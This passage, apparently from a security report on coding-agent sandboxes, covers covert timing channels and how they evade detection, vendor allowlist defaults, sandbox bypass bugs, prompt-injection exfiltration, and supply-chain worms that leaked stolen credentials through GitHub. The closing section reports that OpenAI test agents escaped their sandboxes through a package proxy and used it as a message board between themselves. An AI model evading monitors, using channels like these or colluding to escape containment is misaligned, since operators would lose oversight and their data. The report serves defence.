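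*Detecting Covert Timing Channels* (Gianvecchio and Wang, 2007) added two channels that are harder to detect. One reuses delays recorded from legitimate traffic, so each delay looks normal but their order does not. The other uses JitterBug, a keyboard device that slightly delays keystrokes in a remote login session. In the paper's experiment, the device lengthened the average gap between packets only from 1.264 to 1.274 seconds.

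They proposed two tests based on entropy. The first examines the distribution of delays in fine detail to detect small shifts in how often each delay occurs. The second, corrected conditional entropy, measures how well recent delays predict the next one. Replaying the delays of legitimate traffic in a different order destroys their patterns over time, which makes the next delay harder to predict.

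The table gives the share of covert samples that each test caught when Gianvecchio and Wang set its false positive rate to 1 percent.

| Test | Cabuk's channel | Replayed delays | JitterBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov, a standard comparison of distributions | 100% | 2% | 1% |
| Cabuk's test for constant variance | 49% | 4% | 2% |
| Entropy | 100% | 2% | 100% |
| Corrected conditional entropy | 100% | 100% | 4% |

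An inspector needs both entropy tests to catch all three channels, which could raise the false alarm rate to as much as 2 percent. Unlike the DNS bound, these results guarantee nothing about channels the researchers did not test. Gianvecchio and Wang expected that a sender would have to give up capacity to evade the tests, but they left open whether evasion would be practical.

Detection may also come too late to stop a credential from leaking. These tests use samples of 2,000 packets, and in the two harder channels each gap between packets carries about one bit. By the time the inspector has a full sample, about 2,000 bits may have leaked, enough for six access tokens. An alert would still let the operator revoke the tokens and stop a longer transfer.

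A defender can slow a timing channel without detecting it. Borders estimated that using a proxy to delay each web request by a random time of up to one second would remove about 5 bits of timing information per request.

### Applying the results to coding agents

None of the traffic in these measurements came from coding agents, so the conclusions that follow are inferences.

An allowlist weakens DNS tunnels if it restricts lookups as well as connections, though some agent sandboxes have left lookups open. A tunnel works only if the receiver controls the name server for the domain being looked up. If the sandbox can look up only github.com and a package registry, the receiver would have to control the name servers of GitHub or the registry. Timing channels are similarly limited, because the receiver must see when each request arrives. Unlike GitHub itself, its ordinary users cannot see this,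 so an outsider would need to monitor the network somewhere along the route.

Paxson and colleagues observed that analysts can quickly dismiss a DNS alert about google.com, since an attacker who controlled Google's name servers would be a far bigger problem than a leak. Their system stops raising alerts about a domain once an analyst has cleared it. This makes sense for DNS, but an operator who applied the same rule to web uploads would overlook the main risk, because anyone with an account can receive data on github.com. The operator would have to clear individual accounts or repositories instead, and keep checking the rest of the domain.

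Borders and Prakash's method probably suits an agent's downloads. Many software projects keep a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package they need. An inspector with the lockfile could predict most of an installation's requests, and a request for an unlisted package would stand out. Predictions would be worse when the agent looks up documentation or tries a new package, which it often has good reason to do.

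The method is much less useful for text the agent writes, because it counts all of that text as new information, just as it does text that a person types into a form. A pull request with 300 new lines of code, at 40 characters a line, would count as 12 kilobytes, the size of 300 access tokens. Compression would reduce the count, but it could not show whether the agent chose those lines for the task or to carry a message.

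The agent's requests to its own model are another large source of outbound traffic. They contain private code by design, and each one often repeats much of the conversation so far. An inspector could ignore the repeated text, but the rest would include files the agent has just read, and a file it read for the wrong reason might look like any other.

Operators have an advantage over the inspectors in these studies because a company can record every command its agent runs more easily than it can record everything its employees do. Borders suggested that software on the user's computer could report clicks and keystrokes, which the inspector could replay to see whether the same requests resulted. Replaying an agent's commands could explain the requests that installers and other programs made, but it would not explain why the agent chose those commands or wrote a particular comment.

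The timing tests may produce more false alarms on agent traffic. Gianvecchio and Wang built their profile of normal traffic from 10 million packets of each type. The pauses between an agent's requests depend on how much text the model generates, how busy the vendor's servers are and how long each command runs, so a new model could make the old profile useless. Even at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, a thousand sandboxes producing one sample an hour each would generate 240 false alarms a day. Random delays look more practical, because a coding agent can tolerate an extra second per request better than a person browsing the web.

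Fleets of agents also weaken the DNS bound, because it applies to each computer separately. If a thousand sandboxes each sent just under 4 kilobytes a day to the same domain, about 4 megabytes could leave without triggering an alert. An operator could avoid this by counting the whole fleet as one computer. The combined traffic would cross the threshold more often, but sandboxes that run similar tasks should make many of the same lookups, and repeated lookups compress well.

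## What coding-agent products allow, and the failures they have disclosed

An operator who does not build a network filter relies on the coding agent's default network settings, which differ widely between vendors. By default, the agent in OpenAI's Codex cloud service has no internet access, while Cursor's cloud agents can reach any host.

The table compares products from six vendors. It draws on documentation from GitHub, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, Cursor's *Secrets & Network* and Google's *FAQ* for its coding agent Jules. Claude Code has two rows because its sandbox on a developer's own machine works differently from the environment Anthropic hosts. MCP servers are programs that give an agent extra tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. "None listed" means the vendor's page describes no such control.

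| Product | Network by default | Default list | Limits on uploads | What the filter covers | Limits the vendor states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | On, with a filter | GitHub's own hosts, package and container registries, Linux packages, certificate authorities | Rules can name a URL path | Processes the agent starts through its Bash tool; not MCP servers or setup steps | Sophisticated attacks may bypass it |
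| OpenAI Codex, cloud | Off for the agent, on for setup scripts | None; an optional preset has 71 domains | Optional limit to request types that normally only read | The agent's work; not setup scripts | Turning access on brings risks of prompt injection and leaked code or secrets |
| Claude Code, own machine | Sandbox off | Empty once the sandbox is on | None, unless the operator supplies an inspecting proxy | Shell commands and the processes they start; not built-in web tools or MCP servers | Broad domains such as github.com can create paths for exfiltration |
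| Claude Code, cloud | On, with a filter | More than 130 entries, including code hosts, registries and cloud storage | GitHub API requests only for repositories attached to the session | Most session traffic; GitHub requests and MCP connectors take other routes | The GitHub proxy does not limit which branches the agent can update |
| GitLab Duo, remote flows | On, with a filter if the sandbox can start | The customer's GitLab server, GitLab's agent service, local addresses | None listed | The whole run | No filter if the sandbox fails, unless an administrator requires one |
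| Cursor cloud agents | On, without a filter | All hosts | None listed | The agent's outbound traffic, in the two filtered modes | Attackers could trick the agent into uploading code |
| Google Jules | On | None listed | None listed | None listed | Users should take the same precautions as on any shared machine |

### Defaults

OpenAI's Codex gives setup scripts full internet access so that they can install dependencies, then turns access off before the agent starts. The agent can't download another package partway through its work unless the operator has enabled internet access for that environment.

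According to OpenAI, the default Codex sandbox also blocks network access on a developer's own computer. Claude Code's local sandbox is off until the user turns it on. Its list of allowed domains starts empty, and in the ordinary mode Claude Code asks the user to approve each new domain. The user can approve a domain permanently, so the list may grow through many separate decisions that nobody reviews together.

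People also get tired of approving requests, and Anthropic built Claude Code's auto mode partly to reduce this "approval fatigue". In auto mode, Claude lists the hosts that a command needs, and a separate model reviews them along with the command. Access to an approved host lasts only while that command runs. This shortens the exposure, but a request for github.com looks reasonable for many commands.

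In its own use of Codex, OpenAI lets the agent connect to expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. It also restricts Codex's web fetches to OpenAI's cache, so the agent reads a stored page without sending a request to the site.

Some filters fail open, meaning that the agent keeps working without them. GitLab's agent runs unsandboxed if the sandbox software is missing or lacks the privileges it needs. The job log shows a warning, but the agent can reach any address that the underlying machine can. Claude Code also runs commands without its local sandbox by default if the sandbox cannot start. Both vendors offer a setting that stops the work instead, and an operator who relies on the filter should turn it on. GitLab says its setting cannot guarantee isolation when a project supplies its own software image, because the project then controls which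 program runs as the sandbox.

Cursor's agents run all terminal commands without asking for approval, and Cursor warns that this creates a risk of exfiltration through prompt injection. A customer can limit the agents' network access to an allowlist, but even the strictest mode still lets them reach Cursor's own services and code-hosting providers. Only Enterprise administrators can stop individual users from changing the team's setting.

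Google runs Jules in a virtual machine with internet access and advises users not to commit keys or passwords to their repositories. Following that advice reduces what any agent could leak, although the private code itself still has to be in the machine.

### What the lists include

GitLab's list of recommended domains has about 170 entries, more than twice as many as the Codex preset, partly because GitLab often lists several hostnames for the same service. Both lists, along with the default list for Claude Code's cloud sessions, include GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket, which are public code hosts that accept uploads. GitLab keeps its list off by default and warns that the added domains could allow exfiltration.

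The lists differ more in how they treat cloud storage, where a provider's customers share a domain. Claude Code's default cloud list includes wildcards for all of amazonaws.com and for storage at Google and Cloudflare. PromptArmor's warning about Amazon wildcards therefore applies to a vendor's default as well as to lists operators write themselves. GitLab's optional list has a somewhat narrower Amazon wildcard that still covers storage.

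Cursor's agents upload screenshots and videos to one Amazon storage address, and Cursor tells customers to allow that exact address instead of a wildcard for the region. The wildcard would let a hijacked agent reach every Amazon customer's storage there. Some entries in GitHub's allowlist are similarly specific. The *Copilot-Zulassungslistenreferenz*, the German edition of its allowlist reference, lists 20 individual Microsoft storage accounts for build results and permits only certain folders of Google's storage service. Narrow entries like these cause the operator little trouble, since a build usually needs only a few known storage addresses.

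The same default can also expose one customer more than another. GitLab's standard list contains little besides the customer's own GitLab server. If a company runs that server on its private network, outsiders ordinarily cannot read what the agent writes there. For a gitlab.com customer, the server is a public code host where anyone can read public projects.

### Controls on credentials and repositories

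Anthropic's cloud service restricts GitHub access more closely than a domain filter can. It routes GitHub operations through a dedicated proxy, which keeps the user's real token outside the virtual machine. The session receives a limited credential, which the proxy exchanges for the real token when it forwards a request. The proxy rejects API requests for repositories that the user has not attached to the session, as well as attempts to delete branches or push tags.

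These rules remove many possible receivers. Anything the agent writes to a private attached repository is normally visible only to people who already have access, but an outsider may be able to read a branch that the agent pushes to a public one. Anthropic advises customers to use GitHub's protection rules if they want to restrict which branches the agent can change.

A user can weaken this protection by putting a GitHub token in the environment's settings. The token enters the virtual machine unchanged, and any command the agent runs can read it. This adds a small secret that could leak through another permitted service.

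For other services, Anthropic's cloud proxy can add a stored key to a request after the request leaves the virtual machine. The proxy never adds these keys to requests for several major public package registries, including npm and PyPI, so an agent cannot use them to publish a package there. A key that the user stores as an ordinary environment variable does not have this protection.

Claude Code's local sandbox has a comparable option called masking. Commands receive a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real credential only in requests to hosts the user has allowed. The proxy has to decrypt traffic to do this, and Anthropic labels the decryption setting experimental. By default, sandboxed commands can read most of the computer, including files that hold credentials, and Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credentials to block.

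Cursor replaces the contents of what it calls runtime secrets with a placeholder in the agent's transcript, command results and commits. This should keep a key out of a commit if a careless agent copies it there. But the secrets remain in the virtual machine as environment variables, so a program running there can still use or alter the original values.

### Traffic outside the filter

Copilot's firewall does not cover MCP servers, which may have their own connections to outside services. Claude Code's local sandbox does not cover them either, and its built-in tool for fetching web pages follows separate permission rules. A developer can put all of these behind one boundary by running the whole Claude Code program inside a container or virtual machine. The rules for local Codex cover scripts, programs and the further processes that commands start.

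In Claude Code's cloud service, tools called connectors reach outside services through Anthropic's servers and do not need an entry on the allowlist. If a connector lets the agent write to a company's chat system or issue tracker, removing that service's domain from the allowlist does not stop the agent from writing there. Anthropic recommends turning off any connector that a task does not need.

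When a command fails inside the local sandbox, Claude can also ask to retry it outside, where there is no network filter. Depending on the mode, the user decides, a separate model decides, or the retry runs without review. This helps with tools that do not work in a sandbox, but containment then depends on the user or model judging the request correctly. An administrator can disable the feature.

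When Copilot's firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request that shows the blocked address and the command that made the request. This gives reviewers a chance to notice an agent that is looking for a way past the firewall. An upload to a permitted domain produces no such warning.

GitHub says its firewall protects against common scenarios but is not a comprehensive solution. Anthropic says any isolation that permits outbound traffic can still leak data the agent can read. These admissions are credible because vendors have commercial reasons to present their products favorably. But vendors also have legal reasons to publish broad disclaimers, so the warnings do little to help estimate how likely a leak is.

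### Bugs that opened the filter

Even a narrow allowlist fails if the software enforcing it has a bug. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes two such bugs in Claude Code's network sandbox, which became generally available on October 20, 2025.

One bug caused Claude Code's strictest network setting, which was meant to block all outbound traffic, to allow all of it. Anthropic fixed the bug on November 26, 2025. The entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, named an underlying library instead of Claude Code. Aonan Guan, a vulnerability researcher, said users of the setting were never told that their sandbox had effectively been off for five weeks.

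Guan found the other bug, which could make the filter approve a connection to a forbidden host. Anthropic says its security team discovered the bug and released a fix on March 31, 2026, three days before Guan reported it. Guan says the fix came in a slightly later version, in April. By either account, the filter was vulnerable for more than five months. Guan complained that Anthropic had not given the bug a CVE identifier or mentioned it in the release notes, so an operator who had postponed the update would have had no particular reason to install it quickly.

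GitLab's sandbox and Claude Code both use Anthropic's open-source Sandbox Runtime. A flaw in shared software can affect several products, although SecurityWeek reports these two flaws only in Claude Code. Outside researchers can examine Claude Code's sandbox code, which probably makes flaws easier to find, so the reports are not evidence that it is less secure than its competitors.

Guan argued that the second bug would have been especially useful to an attacker who could also hijack the agent. He and other researchers had recently shown that attackers could use comments and titles on GitHub to hijack automated coding tools from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. An attacker would need the hijack to control the agent and the bug to get data past the filter.

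A misaligned agent would not need to be hijacked, but it would have to find the bug and choose to use it. Neither disclosure includes a test of whether an agent would do that unprompted, and SecurityWeek describes no theft through either bug. The reports show that the bugs existed and roughly how long they lasted. OpenAI's July 2026 incident is more direct evidence of what agents may do without an outside attacker.

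### Filters that worked as designed

Data can also leak without a bug in the filter. In 2026, researchers reported that a sandbox in Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, left name resolution open, which makes a DNS tunnel possible. The finding doesn't show how often anyone has used such a tunnel.

In the Claude Cowork case, a permitted domain also served other customers' accounts. PromptArmor documented the problem two days after Anthropic previewed the product in January 2026. The Decoder reported that the manipulation was first demonstrated on Claude Haiku, Anthropic's weakest model, and also worked on Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable. No step required a person's approval. Two successful demonstrations are not enough to establish how often the attack would succeed.

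The weakness was older than Cowork. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* notes that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported a similar leak in Claude Code in October 2025, and that Anthropic had not fixed it. He reported it about three months before Cowork launched, so Anthropic released a new product with a weakness it had reason to know about.

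PromptArmor said it published the demonstration to help users recognize the "suspicious actions" that Anthropic had warned them about, according to Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026). That warning left much of the burden of detection on users, but an office worker would have struggled to spot this leak because the files went to Anthropic's own servers, which Cowork contacts constantly.

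TechNadu reported that Anthropic initially said it would update Cowork's virtual machine. The eventual fix was the proxy that accepts only the session's own token. According to InfoQ (2026), this proxy also blocks certain headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. Checking the token alone would not have prevented those fetches.

The attacker supplied the account key, so the demonstration does not show whether a misaligned agent would look for another account or could obtain one.

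Anthropic could add the token check easily because it ran both the sandbox and the service receiving the files, and it knew which token belonged to each session. Most operators do not run the code hosts and registries on their allowlists. They can restrict accounts only if the provider supports it, as GitHub does for enterprises, or if they put their own proxy in front of the service.

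## Supply-chain attacks that moved stolen data through GitHub and package registries

Since August 2025, attackers have repeatedly used GitHub to collect data stolen from developers in supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they install. People planned these attacks, so they do not show what a misaligned agent would choose to do. But the malware ran on the kinds of machines where coding agents work, and it often sent data through services that an agent's allowlist usually permits. These attacks have thousands of documented victims and provide the largest body of evidence on whether stolen data gets out through allowed services in practice.

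### How an infected package reaches credentials

When a developer installs a JavaScript package, npm may also install dozens of packages that the package depends on. Any of them can include a script that runs during installation with the developer's permissions, so it can usually read the same keys and passwords as the developer's own programs. Many legitimate packages need these scripts to finish setup. GitHub, which owns npm, is turning install scripts off by default in npm 12 because attackers use them to steal credentials quickly.

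Software can install a malicious package without the developer typing the install command. OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025), an advisory about an attack on the build tool Nx, lists AI agents and code editors among the programs that may install a package unprompted. During that attack, Nx's extension for the editor VS Code installed the newest version of Nx when a developer opened the editor, just to check the version number.

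A sandboxed agent can install an infected package too, because its allowlist permits the registry. If the allowlist also permits GitHub and the sandbox contains a GitHub token, the malware can upload stolen data there.

Build servers also install packages automatically, and they often hold the credentials for publishing a company's software. The cloud security company Wiz reported in *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025) that only 23 percent of infections in a November 2025 attack were on developers' own machines. Most of the infected systems were Linux containers, which many agent sandboxes also use.

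Install-time theft is older than these attacks. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) studied 174 malicious packages from 2015 to 2019. More than half ran their malicious code during installation, and more than half were built to steal data. The packages stayed available for 209 days on average. Most were new packages with names that resembled popular ones, whereas the attackers of 2025 and 2026 infected packages that were already popular. This gave them many more victims, but also led to their discovery within hours.

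*Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (Ladisa, Plate and colleagues, 2023) catalogued 107 ways to get malicious code into open-source software and linked them to 94 real incidents, but it covers much less about how stolen data gets out. The standard reference for exfiltration is MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, which lists exfiltration to a code repository as a separate technique. According to that entry, a popular service gives an attacker cover if machines on the network already use it. In 2023 MITRE added another entry for webhooks, which are web addresses that accept data from other programs. For code repositories, MITRE recommends using a web proxy to block unauthorized services, but this does not help a company whose developers need GitHub.

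### s1ngularity

In August 2025, an attacker stole the token that Nx's developers used to publish on npm. In *S1ngularity*, the project's own account of the incident, Strumpflohner says Nx has about 6 million installs a week. On August 26, the attacker published infected versions of eight packages over about two hours. The malware collected credentials, created a public repository in the victim's GitHub account, and posted the data there. Each repository's name contained "s1ngularity", which became the name of the attack.

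Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that more than 1,700 users had secrets posted in public. The posts contained over 2,000 different secrets that researchers verified as real. The attacker then used stolen GitHub tokens to make public more than 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts, including over 700 repositories from one organization. In a later round, the attacker used two hijacked accounts to publish more than 500 repositories belonging to a single organization.

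A network filter could have protected the exposed repositories only by blocking the token from leaving the victim's network. The code was already on GitHub's servers, so the attackers could make it public without sending any of it out of that network.

The attacker had earlier sent Nx's publishing token to a service that records data sent to it, apparently webhook.site. That site limits anonymous users to 100 records, too few for an attack with thousands of victims. Wiz believes the attacker chose GitHub because it could handle data from that many victims and, like webhook.site, required no server that investigators might trace. This weakens the argument by Stride and PromptArmor that attackers usually need their own server. The attacker seems to have preferred GitHub even though no allowlist blocked other destinations.

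The malware uploaded data only if the victim had GitHub's command-line tool and the malware could create a repository. This required a working login as well as access to GitHub's domain. On other machines, the malware may have gathered secrets and left them on the disk, and nobody knows how many such machines there were.

The malware also prompted any AI coding tools on the victim's computer, including Claude and Gemini, to search it for sensitive files. About half the victims had at least one such tool. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and the AI search led to stolen data in fewer than a quarter of cases overall. The instructions came from an attacker, so the refusals are weak evidence of how an agent pursuing its own aims would behave.

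### The Shai-Hulud worms

The next attack, in September 2025, was Shai-Hulud, a worm (a program that spreads by itself). It searched each machine for an npm publishing token and used it to infect the other packages that the same developer maintained. The security company Socket disclosed the worm on September 15, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025).

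On September 23, CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025) reported over 180 infected packages, while *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reported over 500. The higher figure is better supported because GitHub said that week that it had removed more than 500 packages (Decipher, 2025).

The Shai-Hulud malware sent stolen credentials to an address the attackers controlled on webhook.site and also posted them in a public GitHub repository. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the malware created this repository in the victim's account. CISA advised organizations to block webhook.site, which would have stopped the first transfer but left the credentials public on GitHub.

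A new version appeared on November 24, 2025. Chehab's *Root Cause Analysis* reports that it infected 17 packages from Postman, which makes tools for testing software interfaces. The last of them stayed available for about six hours. The analytics company PostHog removed its infected packages the same morning, according to ilert's *Postmortem Library*.

Wiz collected over 30,000 repositories of data from this second worm. These contained up to 400,000 different strings that looked like secrets, but the malware's scanner had verified only about 10,000 of them, and more than half of those were login tokens that expire quickly. Wiz still found thousands of critical secrets from hundreds of companies. About a week after the attack began, over 60 percent of the leaked npm tokens still worked.

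The worm posted stolen data in more than 500 GitHub accounts. If it found no GitHub login on a machine, it used one stolen from an earlier victim and posted the data in that victim's account. Removing GitHub credentials from a machine is therefore a weaker defense than it seemed from s1ngularity alone, because the machine's data could still leak through GitHub. A company that used GitHub's enterprise restriction on accounts should have been able to block these uploads.

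Posting under other people's accounts also made the leak harder to investigate. A company could search all of its own GitHub accounts and find nothing, even though its secrets were public in a stranger's repository.

### The attacks of 2026

Some attackers still used their own servers. In March 2026, a group stole the publishing token for LiteLLM, a Python package that lets programs use many language models, by first compromising Trivy, a security scanner. The same day, Coopersmith (2026) warned other security specialists in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added* that the Trivy attack was spreading to more packages.

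The infected LiteLLM versions had more than 119,000 downloads from PyPI, the main registry of Python packages, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). Integrity360 reports that the malware sent credentials to a domain that imitated LiteLLM's own. A short allowlist of developer services would have blocked that transfer.

The LiteLLM malware was discovered partly because the attackers made a mistake that caused it to copy itself until it crashed a researcher's computer. *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (Willison, 2026) links to the account of Callum McMahon, who used Claude to confirm the infection and decide how to report it. The attackers then flooded the GitHub issue where people were discussing the attack and used a maintainer's account to close it.

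On May 11, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, which many web developers use, in about six minutes. The malware spread to at least 169 packages on npm and PyPI and used GitHub as one of three channels for stolen data, according to NewMaxx's *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (2026). Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, replaced its exposed tokens but missed one, which the attackers used to copy private repositories, according to Gridinsoft's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages With Signed Malware*. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the damage did not extend beyond the company's GitHub environment.

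In July, attackers infected five versions of packages from AsyncAPI, a project for describing how programs exchange messages. The versions appeared within about ninety minutes, according to Microsoft (2026). The malware ran when a program loaded an infected package, so turning off install scripts would not have stopped it.

ChainDrop, a worm that appeared in August, encrypted stolen credentials and tried to send them to the attackers' server. If that failed, it posted them in a new public GitHub repository. Microsoft counted more than 400 infected packages, while the security company Aikido found over 1,300, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reports that 400 infected packages had two billion monthly installs.

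ChainDrop's fallback is the clearest evidence that attackers can adapt to allowlists. If a company's allowlist had blocked the attackers' server but permitted GitHub, the malware would have used GitHub instead. This would have happened even if the attackers only wanted a backup in case somebody shut down their server. Microsoft does not say whether they had allowlists in mind.

ChainDrop could also add files to a victim's repositories that restarted the malware when somebody later used Claude or VS Code there. A coding agent could then run the malware without installing an infected package.

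Similar attacks continued in September, when a known Shai-Hulud payload turned up in four new npm releases (Woollacott, 2026, *Is Shai-Hulud back?*). In November, attackers used 4,837 stolen GitHub accounts to propose changes to 61,764 repositories (TechRadar, *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*). The malware ran in more than 1,800 of those repositories and took credentials from their build systems (Zorz, 2026, *Check your GitHub repos*). That is only about 3 percent, but attackers who can automate the requests may not need a higher success rate. Trent (2026) argues in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* that such worms became ordinary during 2026.

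### How quickly people noticed

The table covers the attacks with the best-documented timing. Times run from the first infected release, except where the table gives a date.

| Attack | Packages infected | Known exposure | Where the data went | Detection | Removal of packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1ngularity, August 2025 | 8 | Secrets of 1,700+ users; 6,700+ private repositories | Public repositories in victims' accounts | 2 hours | 4 hours for six packages, 12 hours for two |
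| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | 500+ | Developer and cloud credentials | Attackers' endpoint and public repositories | Disclosed September 15 | 500+ removed by September 22 |
| Shai-Hulud 2.0, November 2025 | 17 from Postman alone | 30,000+ repositories of stolen data | Public repositories, some in other victims' accounts | Same day | About 6 hours at Postman |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 1 | 119,000+ downloads | Attackers' server | 1 hour 19 minutes | 2 hours 32 minutes |
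| telnyx, 2026 | 1 | Credentials and files | Attackers' server | 1 hour 45 minutes | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| TanStack, May 2026 | 42 | Credentials; Grafana's private repositories | GitHub and two other channels | 20 minutes | Marked as unsafe the same day |

The attackers also obtained the publishing token for Telnyx, a Python package, through the Trivy compromise. The TanStack time comes from heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*, which credits an outside researcher with the discovery.

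These attacks did a lot of damage within a few hours. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version automatically. Deleting a package does not recover the data it has already stolen. GitHub began hiding the s1ngularity repositories about ten and a half hours after the first infected release, but almost 90 percent of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day later.

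In most of these cases, people noticed the infected package before they noticed the stolen data. Nx's users reported strange behavior, and a crash exposed the malware in LiteLLM. Victims often noticed nothing. When Wiz contacted more than 50 major organizations affected by s1ngularity, the vast majority said this was the first they had heard of it. Their secrets had been posted publicly under searchable names, but often in employees' personal accounts that the company did not monitor.

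Provenance is a signed record of where a package was built, and its absence became a less reliable sign of infection during the year. Nx's developers knew that the malicious releases did not come from their build system because the releases lacked provenance. But the TanStack attackers published through the project's own trusted process, according to a GitHub advisory. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an infected package from September 2026 that had valid provenance.

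### What each feature carried

The attacks used different features of GitHub and npm for different purposes. Only repositories have a long record of carrying stolen data.

| Feature | Documented use | Who could read it | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New public repositories | s1ngularity and both Shai-Hulud worms; fallback in ChainDrop | Anyone; mainly the attackers in ChainDrop, which encrypted the data | Repeated names and descriptions; account logs |
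| Private repositories made public | s1ngularity, 6,700+ repositories | Anyone | New names on victims' profiles; account logs |
| Issues | No stolen data in these attacks; Nx's developers used them to warn victims | Anyone, in a public repository | Does not apply |
| Gists | Accidental leaks by AI companies; no stolen data in these attacks | Anyone who found the gist | A search by Wiz |
| Commit metadata | ChainDrop could learn its server's address from a signed commit; no stolen data | Anyone | Microsoft's analysis of the malware |
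| Package publishing | Spread malware in the worms; no stolen data in these attacks | Anyone who downloaded the package | Outside researchers, users' reports, missing provenance |

Repositories suited these attackers because they hold large files and a stolen token is often enough to create one. Attackers who can create repositories have little reason to try less convenient features such as issues and gists, so the small number of recorded cases involving those features does not show that they are safer. These attacks also provide no evidence about what an agent would do if it could write issues but not create repositories.

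The evidence on gists comes from accidental leaks rather than thefts. Briefly's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* summarizes a Wiz study of 50 AI companies that found verified secrets from 65 percent of them, some in gists. According to IT Pro's article of the same title, one company had left a token in a deleted copy of a repository, and the token gave access to about a thousand private models.

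ChainDrop used a commit to send information the other way, from the attackers to the malware. An operator who blocked all uploads but allowed reading from GitHub would leave this route open. The route matters more for malware that needs instructions than for an agent that can plan for itself.

The worms showed that malware on a victim's machine can publish to a package registry if it finds the right token. They used this access to infect more machines, so registries have a lot of experience finding malicious code. GitHub scans every version of the more than 30,000 packages published on npm each day and finds hundreds with malicious code. The attacks do not show how well such scanning would catch a package that contained private data but no malware.

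### How far the comparison with a misaligned agent holds

The technical part of the comparison is sound because an agent with a GitHub token in its sandbox has the same access the s1ngularity malware had, and a domain filter would treat their uploads the same way.

However, the attacks are a poor guide to how often such transfers succeed. Researchers counted the repositories that the malware created but could not count the machines where a filter or a missing login stopped it. Their figures therefore cannot show how many leaks allowlists prevented.

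The attackers also knew where the stolen data would appear and were ready to collect it, an advantage that a misaligned agent may lack. But someone might still quickly find a secret that an agent posted publicly. Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers put working Amazon keys in 75 private repositories and made each repository public for between one minute and twelve hours. Outsiders began to find the repositories after about six minutes. A public leak of credentials can therefore harm a company even if the agent has not arranged for anyone to collect them.

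But strangers who find a key will probably use it for their own purposes. The supply-chain attacks provide no evidence of how an agent would find a recipient willing to serve its goals.

Most of these attackers made little effort to hide the stolen data. Shai-Hulud used the same repository name for every victim, which let researchers find the data, estimate the damage and warn people. ChainDrop encrypted its data but did not hide the repositories, which all had the same description. Speed mattered more to the attackers than secrecy, since they could use many tokens before anyone revoked them. A misaligned agent that expected to keep working for months would have more reason to be discreet, and a single leak would not produce thousands of matching repositories for researchers to find.

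A careless agent, or one that saw nothing wrong with publishing the data, might not hide the leak. Agents have already published material without permission in ways that were easy to see. So not every leak by an agent would be well hidden, though well-hidden leaks are less likely to appear in the public record.

With a misaligned agent, defenders would also lose their most useful source of warnings, outside researchers. Anyone could download the infected versions of Nx and TanStack, so researchers could examine them. An agent in one company's sandbox does not need an infected package, so outsiders would have nothing to examine until the stolen data appeared. Waiting a few days before installing new releases, as PyPI recommends, would have avoided most of these infections but would not stop the agent. The company would have to notice the upload in its own logs, and most of the organizations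 that Wiz contacted after s1ngularity had not noticed theirs.

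## The OpenAI package-proxy incident of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their sandboxes and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. No outside attacker directed them. The agents had no direct internet access and got out through a package proxy, one of the few services OpenAI let them use. This is the best-documented case of misaligned agents moving data through an allowed service, but it is unusual because the agents were taking a test of their hacking ability.

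Two detailed accounts appeared on August 26. OpenAI's technical report covers events from April to late July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) focuses on July 7 to 13. It was written for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

### The sandbox and its shared service

OpenAI's sandboxes were stricter than a typical domain allowlist, because many agents could not even contact a public package registry directly. They installed software through Artifactory, a JFrog package server that OpenAI ran on its own network. Artifactory had internet access to fetch packages. Some agents could also read web content through another internal service, WebCache.

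OpenAI meant most agents to work alone, and each run had its own container. But many agents shared an Artifactory server and a credential that let them store files as well as download packages. Agents could read files that other agents had stored, so the server could serve as a storage channel between them.

### The first notes

Agents wrote their first known file to Artifactory on April 20. On May 8, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not reach. It tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory, but the attempt left a file on the server. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it could not access. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file and left a note in Artifactory asking for it. On May 13, other agents began finding such notes, and over time they came to use the server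 as a message board.

The agents used the credential OpenAI had given them, on a server they had permission to use, so they needed no exploit. A read-only credential would have prevented this version of the board, but agents later found a way to leave messages without a credential.

### Two routes out on May 26

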